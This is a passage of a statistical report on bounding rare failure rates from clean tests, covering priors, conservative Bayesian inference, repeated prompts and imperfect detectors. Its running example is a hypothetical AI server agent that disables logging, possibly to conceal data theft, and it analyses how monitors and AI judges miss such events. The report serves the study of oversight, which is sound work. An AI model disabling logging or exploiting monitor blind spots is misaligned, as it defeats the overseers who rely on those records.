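The two priors lead to different conclusions because they give different weight to very low rates. Under the uniform prior, only one part in 100,000 of the half of the probability not assigned to a rate of zero lies below 1 in 100,000, so a clean test rules out nearly every alternative to zero. Under the logarithmic prior, three of the eight tenfold ranges lie below that rate, and an agent with such a low rate would usually pass the test. A clean test is therefore more persuasive under the uniform prior, even though that prior looks cautious because it expects high rates.

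The lower end of the range also matters, and no test of this size can determine where it should be. After 100,000 clean episodes, the belief is 88% if the company sets the lower end at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100 million, and 64% if it sets it at 1 in a trillion.

*From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* (2026), a study of how language learners interpret never hearing a form, gives the general result. If the prior density near zero is proportional to p^(A − 1), L shrinks roughly as 1/N^A. That gives 1/N for the uniform prior and 1/√N for Jeffreys' prior, under which the 100,000-episode figure would be 99.8%. If every positive rate must be at least some fixed minimum, L shrinks exponentially. For example, if an agent with a dangerous tendency misbehaves in at least 1 in 1,000 episodes on average, it has practically no chance of completing 100,000 without misbehaving. In *On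 the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, Bertolino and Strigini (1996) call this property of a program its testability, the probability that it fails under test if it contains a fault. Evidence that a dangerous tendency would cause frequent misbehaviour can therefore be more useful than extra trials.

A 74% probability that the rate is exactly zero is not by itself cause for alarm, because most of the other 26% falls on rates far too low for the test to detect. The same posterior gives a 95% probability that the rate is below about 1 in 500,000. This bound is much tighter than the 1 in 33,000 from the rule of three, although much of the difference comes from the logarithmic prior.

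If the detector is right, a single event permanently rules out a rate of exactly zero. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) contrasts this with the uniform prior, under which one event in N trials only doubles the predicted rate, from the 1/(N + 2) expected after no events to 2/(N + 2).

### Can a language model's rate be exactly zero?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a positive probability for every token in its vocabulary, though the computer may round very small ones to zero. If the program that picks the token samples from the full list, every possible continuation has some chance of appearing, including a command that disables logging. Changing the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less random, rescales the probabilities without removing any token.

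Other ways of picking the next token do exclude some tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) gives the definition of nucleus sampling, in which every token outside the set has a probability of exactly zero. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so with a fixed prompt and no other randomness, it produces the behaviour either every time or never.

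In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often the next word in human-written text fell outside what five open models could produce. When only the 10 most probable tokens were allowed, about 18% of the human choices were unreachable. With 50 tokens allowed, or with nucleus sampling at 90%, about 8% were. They describe reachability as a property of the model and the decoding rule together, so changing the rule can make a token reachable again without changing the model.

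Truncation gives little support to a claim that a behaviour can never happen. An agent can disable logging with many commands, and truncation excludes the behaviour only if it blocks all of them in every context that users will create. A token that is improbable after one prompt may be the most probable after another. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that exclusion rates for single tokens do not show whether a model can generate a whole passage. Greedy decoding has the same limit, since a behaviour with zero probability on one prompt may still occur on another.

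A positive rate can still be too small to matter. If a harmful command needed ten tokens and each had a probability of one in a million, the probability of the whole command would be 1 in 10^60, which is effectively zero for any decision. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) make a related point about self-driving cars, that even a long history could not distinguish systems with no design faults from systems whose faults cause only very rare failures. Prior probability placed on a rate of exactly zero is best understood as covering both kinds of system.

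For an AI agent, the most believable claims that a dangerous behaviour has zero probability are about the software around the model. If the company lets the agent choose only from a fixed list of commands, and none of them can stop or erase logs, the agent cannot issue such a command whatever probabilities the model assigns. This resembles the narrow cases that Bertolino and Strigini accept, because engineers can check the list and the program that enforces it. Those checks are then the basis for believing the probability is zero, and the 100,000 episodes add little.

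### Conservative Bayesian inference

An expert can often defend one or two statements about a failure rate but not a complete prior distribution, such as a Beta curve. A group of reliability researchers, many of them at City, University of London, have worked on this problem for years. In their method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. The method then considers every prior that fits those beliefs and reports the most pessimistic result.

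Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the server agent's rate is at most 1 in a million, perhaps because of how the company built it, but does not specify the rest of the prior. The company wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior consistent with this puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in a million and the remaining 10% just above 1 in 10,000, where a bad agent is hardest to distinguish from a good one. The odds in favour of the lower rate start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1. Each clean episode multiplies them by (1 − 0.000001)/(1 − 0.0001), so about 7,550 are enough. The rule of three would require about 30,000. If the assessor had been only 10% sure, the number would be about 52,000.

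Zhao and colleagues did the same calculation for self-driving cars. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a car kills no more often per mile than human drivers. With the conservative method, an assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, and one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. So the conservative method can require less testing than the classical one if the assessor has good grounds for a strong belief.

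Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compare the method with a Beta prior. They consider safety software that acts only on demand, such as a reactor's shutdown system, and ask how many demands it must handle without failure before an assessor can be about 99% sure that it will handle the next 46. With a uniform Beta prior, the answer is 4,602. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to failure rates below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. With the worst prior that matches those three probabilities, the answer is 46,861. For two other claims that also need 4,602 demands under the uniform prior, the worst-case figures are 49,322 and 51,882.

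The assessors agree on all three probabilities, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from how the uniform prior spreads belief within each range. Under the uniform prior, nearly all the probability above 1 in 10,000 is on failure rates high enough for a few thousand clean demands to rule out. In the worst prior for the 46-demand claim, that whole share, 99.99% of the total, is at a rate of about 1 in 4,200. That rate is only slightly too high for the claim to hold, so shifting belief away from it takes far more clean demands.

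Nobody believes that prior, and Salako and Muhammad accept that their worst priors do not describe what the assessor thinks. They answer the complaint that the method is too pessimistic by arguing that it is only as conservative as the assessor's stated beliefs and the observations allow. A disappointing result identifies an unfavourable possibility that the evidence has not yet excluded. An assessor with grounds to exclude it can state a further belief, and as the stated beliefs become more detailed, the answer approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian calculation. This seems right, provided that people read 46,861 as a number that would satisfy anyone who held those three beliefs, and not as an estimate of what a reasonable person needs.

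The complaint that worst-case priors are too pessimistic has more force in the long run. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% sure that a failure rate is below 0.0005. Before any testing, the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is about 0.0105, nearly all of it from the 1% chance that the expert is wrong. After only 50 demands without a failure, it drops to 0.00057. But it can never fall below 0.0005, even after a billion such demands, because the worst-case prior puts no probability on lower failure rates. Bishop and colleagues concede that most real experts would become more optimistic than this prior allows.

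Two proposed solutions both require more from the expert. The first is to state a belief about a lower rate as well, but people are notoriously poor at judging such extreme probabilities. The second is to assign some probability to a rate of exactly zero. Even a tiny prior probability of a zero rate will approach certainty after enough demands without the behaviour, so it needs careful justification.

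No single prior is conservative for every purpose. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for an upper bound is optimistic for the average failure rate, and that the worst prior for the average is optimistic for an upper bound. The calculations also depend on the model of the trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to trials that may be correlated.

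### Evidence other than test counts

A prior can also include evidence other than trial counts. Regulators already use such evidence but seldom quantify it. When Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, the software in its main protection system was supposed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the quality of the development process, the testing and the analysis of the code supported that figure. The regulators eventually accepted 1 in 1,000, after a review showed that the plant would still be safe enough. Later tests supported the weaker claim with high confidence, but nobody had stated how confident the experts were in either number.

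For an AI agent, the comparable evidence would include how the company trained it, what researchers found when they examined the model's internal workings, and how similar models behaved. How much each piece of evidence should change the prior depends on how often it would look the same for a bad model. Suppose an inspection method finds a hidden tendency to sabotage in 80% of the models that have one, and raises a false alarm on 10% of the models that don't. Then 20% of bad models and 90% of good ones would pass. A pass lowers the probability that the agent is bad from 50% to 18%, which can then serve as the prior for the test of 10,000 episodes. If nobody has measured those percentages, nobody can justify how much weight to give the inspection, however sophisticated it looks. Bertolino and Strigini's demand for statistics on missed faults applies equally here.

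Training history is harder to use when setting a prior. Training an agent not to disable logs is a reason to expect a low rate, but the agent could have learned to behave well only in situations like those in training. A clean test built from similar situations would then repeat evidence already in the prior, and the company would count that evidence twice.

Basing a prior on results from other models depends on a judgement about which models are similar. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) builds a deliberately weak prior from public benchmark results, giving each benchmark equal weight so that the largest table of scores does not dominate. When testing the method, the researchers first remove the target's whole family of results, so that closely related results cannot influence the prediction. The overall average of the benchmark results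 is about 0.507, which is a sensible starting point for a benchmark score but useless as a starting rate for sabotage. A prior for rare misbehaviour requires records of rare misbehaviour, including records from models that turned out badly. If developers publish only clean results, the average rate of misbehaviour in the records will be too low.

*Don't Pass@k* allows an evaluator to add the counts from an earlier test directly to the prior. This is correct if the earlier trials are as informative as new ones. Adding 10,000 clean episodes from another model at full weight assumes that the two models have the same rate of dangerous behaviour, which is usually uncertain.

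The people who choose the prior may also want the agent to pass. A company that chooses its prior after a clean test can reach almost any conclusion it likes, as the range from 64% to 99.999% for the same 100,000 episodes shows. Writing the prior down before the test prevents this. An outsider who still doubts the prior can work backwards from the company's conclusion to the prior belief it requires. For example, with the conservative method and 10,000 clean episodes, a company can claim 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 only if it was about 88% sure, before the first episode, that the rate was at most 1 in a million.

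## From a clean test to a much larger deployment

Suppose the company extends its test of the server agent to 100,000 episodes, again finds no attempt to disable logging, and plans to run the agent a million times for its customers. The 95% upper bound on the rate per episode is now 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000. This bound does not establish whether the agent will try to disable logging at any point in those million uses, which is what the company mainly wants to know.

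If the rate is p and the uses are independent, the chance of no event in M uses is (1 − p)^M. The chance of at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^M

When p is small, this depends almost entirely on M × p, the expected number of events.

| True rate | Chance of a clean test of 100,000 episodes | Chance of at least one event in 1,000,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 33,000 | 5% | practically 100% |
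| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1 million | 90% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.9% | 1% |

An agent with any of the last four rates could easily pass the test, but the chance of an attempt during deployment ranges from 1% to near certainty across those rates. To get a single figure, the company has to weight the possible rates using a prior.

### Predicting the next M uses

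With a uniform prior, the chance of an event in the next trial after N clean ones is 1/(N + 2), so the chance that the next trial is clean is (N + 1)/(N + 2). If it is clean, the record grows to N + 1 clean trials, and the chance that the following one is clean is (N + 2)/(N + 3). Multiplying M of these fractions together gives the chance that all M uses are clean, and nearly everything cancels:

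(N + 1)/(N + 2) × (N + 2)/(N + 3) × … × (N + M)/(N + M + 1) = (N + 1)/(N + M + 1)

Averaging (1 − p)^M over the posterior distribution gives the same answer. When M equals N, the chance of no event is about one half. For the server agent, with 100,000 clean episodes and a million planned uses, it is 9%, so there is a 91% chance of at least one attempt to disable logging. Jeffreys' prior, which gives more weight to very low rates, raises the chance of no event to roughly √(N/(N + M)), which is 71% when M equals N and 30% for the server agent.

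Putting a single estimate of the rate into the formula gives a poor prediction because it ignores the uncertainty about the rate. The observed rate is zero, which would mean no attempts however long the agent runs. The posterior mean is about 1 in 100,000, which would mean only a 0.005% chance of no attempts in a million uses. The true rate could be low enough that the agent will probably make no attempts, or high enough that it will probably make many. Under the uniform prior, the company should expect about 10 attempts on average, but there is a 9% chance of none and a 5% chance of more than 30.

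Reliability engineers have long argued for predictions of this kind. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The design required a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 demands. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough for 99% confidence that the software meets this requirement, but for only an 82% chance that it will handle the next 1,000 demands without a failure.

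Littlewood and Wright call it dangerously misleading to act as if the failure rate were 1 in 1,000, because there is a 1% chance that the rate is higher, and the bound does not limit how much higher. If a regulator knows only that there is a 99% chance of a rate below 1 in 1,000, the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as 1.1%, eleven times the bound.

The choice of target also affects how much more testing is needed after a failure. Suppose the software fails on the last of its 4,602 test demands and engineers repair the fault. If the target is the 99% bound, the repaired software needs only 2,033 more clean demands, fewer than in the original test. If the target is an 82% chance of handling the next 1,000 demands, it needs 5,079 more. Littlewood and Wright prefer the second target partly because failing a test is bad news and should not make the next test easier.

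### What a 5% limit would take

Suppose the company will accept at most a 5% chance of any attempt to disable logging in M uses. The uniform-prior prediction for the probability of no attempts, (N + 1)/(N + M + 1), must then be at least 0.95, so N + 1 must be at least 19 × M. The company needs about 19 clean trials for every planned use, or about 19 million trials for a million uses.

A stricter company might require the chance of an event to be no more than 5% even if the true rate is at its 95% upper bound. The bound is the rate at which (1 − p)^N = 0.05, and the requirement is that (1 − p)^M be at least 0.95. Taking logarithms and dividing gives

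N/M = ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) = 58.4

so this company needs about 58 clean trials for every planned use.

| Accepted chance of any event | Clean trials per use, Jeffreys prediction | Clean trials per use, uniform prediction | Clean trials per use, 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 1 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 4.3 | 9 | 28 |
| 5% | 9.3 | 19 | 58 |
| 1% | 49 | 99 | 298 |

The bound is about three times the uniform prediction because it uses a single rate near the top of the range that the clean test leaves plausible, while the prediction averages over the whole range. After N clean trials, the average rate is about 1/N and the bound is about 3/N. With 19 clean trials per deployment use, the chance of an event is 5% on average but nearly 15% if the rate is at the bound. With 58 trials per use, those chances fall to 1.7% and 5%. Using 58 suits someone who does not trust the uniform prior, but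 under that prior it is more testing than a 5% chance of an event requires.

The company can also calculate how many uses its existing test supports. At the 5% limit, 100,000 clean episodes support about 5,300 uses under the uniform prediction and about 1,700 under the bound. At a million runs a day, customers would reach 5,300 uses in less than eight minutes.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

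In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini derive the same result for software that runs continuously. After a period of failure-free running, there is a 50:50 chance that the software will run for at least as long again without failing. This assumes a prior in which all failure rates are equally likely, which they admit is rather unrealistic. Under that prior, a 50:50 chance of running for a billion hours without failure requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

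A stronger prior shortens the test needed, but most of the confidence then comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who wants to conclude, after a test of only a thousand hours, that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. Under one prior that gives this result, the observer already believed before the test that the chance was 46%, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

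The figure of a billion hours comes from the aviation requirement on catastrophic failures. As Littlewood and Strigini cite it, that requirement excludes software faults. The guidelines for certifying airliner software set no numerical failure rate because their drafters found that no available method could give enough confidence in one. Certification relies instead on good engineering practice, which Littlewood and Strigini consider insufficient evidence for failure rates this low.

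They also doubt that a good record with earlier products can fill the gap. If a development method has succeeded in all ten attempts, the uniform prior still gives an 8% chance that the next product will fall short. Repairing faults as they appear gives diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures achieved after 40 failures, and 70 times the average achieved after 130.

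*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, reaches the same conclusion using standard life testing, in which engineers run copies of a product until some fail. It considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure would also be too little evidence to distinguish this system reliably from one ten times worse. That would require three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

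The obstacle is the required ratio of test trials to uses, which is easier to reach when people use a system rarely and can test it quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the same system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure would fall to 1.3 years. They also note that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. Faster testing helps little with a heavily used AI agent, because a realistic test episode needs about as much computing as a real one, and the company would have to run 19 test episodes for every real one. Some newer methods forecast rare events from how risk varies between prompts, but they need more information than a count of zero.

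### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a useful comparison because human drivers provide a known rate to beat. In 2013, Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they do at least as well. They made the same calculation for injuries and crashes.

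| What the test must show, at 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries | Miles needed for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human rate, with no events in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

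The 275 million miles again come from the rule of three, as 3 divided by the death rate per mile for human drivers. This figure assumes that nobody dies during the test. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish safety before release by test-driving alone, and they recommend pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence arrives.

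In their Bayesian reply, Zhao and colleagues cut the 275 million miles to 69 million for an assessor who was 90% sure before testing that the cars were very safe. That advantage disappears after one death. To reach 95% confidence in a death rate below 0.41 per 100 million miles, an assessor with a uniform prior then needs 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method with the same 90% belief requires 3.88 billion. Under the worst prior consistent with that belief, a death would be extremely unlikely if the cars were very safe, so one death is strong evidence that they are not.

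Real mileage has now almost reached the smallest of the RAND figures for deaths. In September 2026 the driverless taxi company Waymo published results for five American metropolitan areas, where its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death.

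The second figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo puts the difference at 55, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Three crashes still support a strong conclusion when 58 were expected. If the human figure is exact, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 13% of the human rate.

Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance, so even a count of zero would barely reach 95% confidence. The national rate is also a poor match because it includes every kind of road and vehicle, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets where it operates.

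The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. These percentages depend partly on the researchers' judgements about which crashes people would have reported. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies, which report their crashes but not their mileage.

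Waymo opened its service to the public in 2020, so this evidence comes largely from use after release. The company uses other methods, including simulations and a formal safety case, to decide whether a new version is ready, and uses the mileage figures as a check afterwards.

### Which behaviours need such a low rate

Nobody requires the chance of any road death to be below 5%. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so if self-driving cars did all the driving at a tenth of the human death rate, they would still kill thousands of people, but they would be a great improvement. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk, because human surgeons also make mistakes.

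For an AI system, the tolerable rate depends first on how much harm each event does. If each attempt to disable logging takes up ten minutes of an engineer's time, the ten attempts expected in a million uses are a small burden, and 100,000 clean episodes are more than enough. But if one attempt could conceal the theft of every customer's data, a 91% chance of at least one attempt in those million uses is unacceptable.

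Other safeguards can make a higher rate tolerable. The reactor software only had to achieve a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 because the plant had other defences, chiefly a simple backup system that used no software. Under British nuclear guidelines, assessors could never assume a failure rate better than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, however good it seemed. Designers who needed a lower rate for the whole plant had to rely on separate equipment.

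The server agent would benefit in the same way. Suppose access controls on the servers block 99 out of 100 attempts to disable logging. The chance that no attempt succeeds in a million uses is then about N/(N + M/100), which is 91% after 100,000 clean episodes. Without the controls, the chance of no attempt at all was 9%. To limit the chance of any successful attempt to 5%, the company would need about 190,000 clean episodes instead of 19 million.

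This calculation assumes that the controls are as likely to work during an attempt as at any other time. Butler and Finelli warn against making such an assumption without evidence. They describe an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An agent may likewise be most inclined to disable logging when a server is faulty, which may also be when the access controls fail.

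The expected number of attempts also depends on whether the company can catch the first one and respond before more occur. If it spreads the million uses over 100 days, checks the logs every evening, and withdraws the agent after any attempt, the chance of at least one attempt is still 91%, but the expected number falls from about ten to about one. If all million uses happen in one day, the evening check comes too late and the expected number remains about ten.

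A gradual release works the same way. The company could expand use in steps, each small enough to carry only a 5% chance of an event given the clean record so far. Reaching a million uses would take about 47 steps, and the chance that all 47 are clean is still 9%. The steps help only because the company can stop after the first event, so they don't protect against a behaviour that does irreversible damage the first time it occurs.

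## Repeated prompts and detectors that miss

The server agent's 100,000 clean episodes give an upper bound of 0.003% only if every episode is a separate piece of evidence and the detector catches every attempt to disable logging. Real tests often meet neither condition. Companies reuse prompts because running a realistic task again is cheaper than writing a new one. They also rely on automated detectors because 100,000 transcripts (full records of what the agent did) are too many for people to read.

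### A hundred prompts, a thousand samples each

Suppose the company wrote 100 maintenance tasks and ran the agent 1,000 times on each. The agent's output varies from run to run, but the company has sampled only 100 of the tasks that customers might set. As before, assume that the agent disables logging when the disk is full, and that 2% of customers' tasks involve a full disk. A random set of 100 tasks will include no full disk 13% of the time. The company will then record 100,000 clean episodes, even though the agent disables logging in 2% of customers' tasks.

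For a behaviour that needs an unusual prompt, N is therefore 100, and the 95% upper bound on the share of prompts that trigger it is about 3%. Running each prompt a million times would not lower that bound. The bound on the rate per episode is also 3%, unless the company knows how often a triggering prompt produces the behaviour. The 3% figure assumes that the company drew the tasks at random. If engineers wrote all 100 from ten templates, the test may be closer to ten random draws, with a bound of 26%.

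The 0.003% bound is still correct for the agent's average rate on those 100 tasks. If customers run only those tasks, as with a fixed set of nightly jobs, the company can use the bound.

### Effective sample size

Many prompts make a behaviour more likely without making it certain, so the repeats carry some new information. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimated rate:

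design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of samples per prompt and r is the correlation between two samples from the same prompt. If a single sample has variance v, the count of events from m independent samples has variance m × v. Correlation adds a covariance of r × v for each of the m × (m − 1) ordered pairs of samples, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × r.

The *effective sample size* is the number of episodes divided by the design effect, and it gives the number of independent trials that would carry as much information. For a rare behaviour, r is roughly the probability that a prompt that has produced the behaviour once will produce it again on the next sample. If that probability is 1%, the design effect for the company's test is about 11, and the 100,000 episodes have an effective sample size of about 9,100.

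| Correlation (r) | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 0.001 | 2 | 50,000 | 0.006% |
| 0.01 | 11 | 9,100 | 0.033% |
| 0.1 | 101 | 990 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 3% |

The effective sample size can't exceed the number of prompts divided by r, however many times the company repeats its prompts. When r is 0.01, that limit is 10,000. Spreading the same 100,000 episodes over 10,000 prompts, with ten samples each, would raise the effective sample size to about 92,000.

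These figures are only approximate when the test records no events, mainly because such a test can't show whether events cluster and so gives no information about r. The company has to estimate r from another behaviour or from a model that does misbehave, and that estimate may be badly wrong. If the company assumes r is 0.01 and the true value is 1, its bound is about 90 times too low.

The design effect also describes only the variance, but the chance of a clean test depends on the full distribution across prompts of the *elicitation probability* (the probability that one fixed prompt produces the behaviour). With r fixed at 0.01, the true bound can be anywhere from 0.003% to 0.030%. It is near the top of that range if about 3% of prompts trigger the behaviour 1% of the time and the rest never do, and near the bottom if nearly all prompts share the same tiny probability and a very few trigger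 the behaviour every time. The approximation of 0.033% is therefore slightly cautious when r is right, and a bad guess at r is the larger risk.

### Failures that come in bursts

Episodes can depend on one another even when every prompt is different. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao collect reasons why software failures cluster. A sequence of inputs may enter a region where the program fails and stay there for a while, or a first failure may corrupt the program's internal state and make another more likely. An agent that keeps notes between tasks could similarly disable logging once, record it as a useful shortcut and keep doing it.

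The model has two unknowns: the overall probability of failure, and the probability of failure immediately after a failure. When the second is much higher, failures come in bursts separated by long stretches without any. An agent that disables logging in 1 out of 1,000 episodes overall, in bursts averaging 1,000 episodes, would get through a test of 10,000 episodes without an event 99% of the time. If its attempts were independent, it would do so in about 1 out of 22,000 such tests.

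Salako and Zhao apply conservative Bayesian inference to this model, which lets the assessor also state how much they doubt independence. They find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in the system should not test it, because a long enough run without failures will make them less confident.

A made-up example with two agents shows how this can happen. The good agent disables logging once in a million episodes, independently. The bad one does so in 1 episode out of 1,000, but in bursts averaging 10,000 episodes, so a new burst starts about once in 10 million episodes. After one clean episode, the bad agent is therefore slightly more likely than the good one to produce another. Someone who began 90% sure of having the good agent would be 79% sure after a million clean episodes and 0.1% sure after ten million. A few isolated failures would have been evidence against bursts,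 which helps to explain another of their findings, that a system with some failures can deserve more confidence than one with none.

Salako and Zhao suggest that independence is more plausible when the system's state and surroundings reset between demands. The company can do this by starting every episode with a fresh copy of the agent and the server, but a reset doesn't help with repeated prompts.

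### Claims about a training method

If the company claims more broadly that its training method produces agents that leave logging alone, each trial is a training run. Two runs can produce different agents because training starts from random values and uses the data in a random order. The 100,000 episodes provide a lot of evidence about one agent, but that agent is only one sample of those the method could produce.

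Even if the episodes prove that this agent is good, it comes from only one training run, so the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that produce a bad agent is 95%. Five good agents from five runs would lower the bound to 45%. Lowering it to 5% would take 59 runs, all producing good agents, which few developers could afford with a large model. The company doesn't need the extra runs if its claim covers only the agent it is about to release.

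### When the detector misses events

A detector with *sensitivity* s flags a share s of real events. The probability that an episode contains a flagged event is then p × s. A test without any flags bounds that product at about 3/N, so the bound on the rate itself is

p = 3/(N × s)

A detector that catches half of the attempts to disable logging doubles the bound, and one that catches a tenth of them multiplies it by ten. The formula assumes that the detector misses events at random. If it always misses one particular way of disabling logging, its sensitivity to that method is zero, and no number of episodes can bound how often that method is used.

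Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used this kind of calculation to plan the work in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They built AI scanners that search transcripts for flaws in tests of AI agents, such as an answer left where the agent could read it. With a perfect detector, 59 clean transcripts would exclude a flaw rate of 5%. They estimated that they would need about 75 with human reviewers who catch 80% of flaws, and about 120 with a scanner that catches half.

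The measured sensitivities ranged from 0.17 to 0.93, depending on the kind of flaw and the model that ran the scanner. The lowest figure came from only ten confirmed cases, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.46. The formula gives no bound when sensitivity is 0, the lower limit of that interval.

Mohl and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate of sensitivity needs about 100 verified cases. If 10% of transcripts contain the flaw, a reviewer must read about 1,000 to find that many. They struggled to reach 100 even after choosing extra transcripts that the scanners had flagged. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 episodes, the reviewer would have to read about a million.

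Developers can stage events instead, but staged events may be easier to detect. When Mohl and colleagues gave models the answers to their tasks, the models rarely visibly used them. The scanners almost always flagged runs in which the researchers had told the model to reveal what it had been given, but those runs were much less realistic.

The bound should also allow for uncertainty in the detector's sensitivity, s. Suppose the company stages 20 attempts to disable logging and the detector catches all 20. Its sensitivity to attempts of that kind is then at least 83%, with 97.5% confidence. If the flag count is also given 97.5% confidence, both statements hold together with at least 95% confidence, and the bound becomes 3.7/(100,000 × 0.83), or 0.0044%. With a perfect detector it would be 0.003%. Twenty staged attempts are therefore enough to keep the correction modest, provided that they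 resemble real ones.

An automated check can also have a sensitivity close to zero without anyone noticing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's agent for taking food and drink orders. The automated check for failed conversations flagged none of 100, which by the rule of three would mean that at most 3% were defective. Human readers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations.

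The AI judge did notice such problems, and noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But the final check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so none of the notes affected the count. The judge's scoring form also had no category for mistakes with the customer's basket or order confirmation, and 113 of the 114 notes about such mistakes ended up under "brand voice". The formula should therefore use the sensitivity of the whole process, from the transcript to the published number.

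Human readers miss defects too. Two people independently labelled 80 of the company's conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common, so the second reader found only about half of what the first did. These percentages come from one agent and from conversations chosen to be difficult, and they will differ for other systems. Defects that spanned several turns of a conversation were the hardest to catch. OpenAI had a related problem with longer tasks, and added monitoring of whole runs after a long-running model failed in ways that pre-release tests had not captured, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

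### When the detector raises false alarms

A detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 will produce about 100 false flags when run on a million transcripts. If the agent tried to disable logging once, at most one flag in about 101 is real. A reviewer who reads every flagged transcript can still find that attempt if it was flagged, with far less work than reading all million. But after dismissing dozens of false alarms, the reviewer may dismiss the real one too.

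If the company only counts the flags, it can't detect the real attempt, because the number of false flags varies by about ten either way. Even if the company knew the false-positive rate exactly, 100 flags would be compatible with up to 18 real, flagged attempts in the million. If reviewers checked all 100 flags and found them all false, that limit would be 3.

The company also has to estimate the false-positive rate. One false flag among 10,000 harmless transcripts is compatible with a rate of up to 4.7 in 10,000, or 470 false flags in a million. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which uses language models to label content, puts most of its checking effort into harmless examples for this reason. If the true rate is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false.

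The share of flags that are real depends on how common the events are, so it can change from one dataset to another. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports results for one detector on three pools of data. In two pools, events were very common, and an average of about 96% of flags were real. In the third, events made up 10.5% of cases, and only 18% of flags were real. A developer who validates a monitor on transcripts full of staged misbehaviour and then uses it on ordinary traffic should expect a similar drop.

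### Correcting an AI judge's counts

When a detector makes both kinds of mistake, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true rate from the share of trials it flags:

true rate = (flagged share − f)/(s − f)

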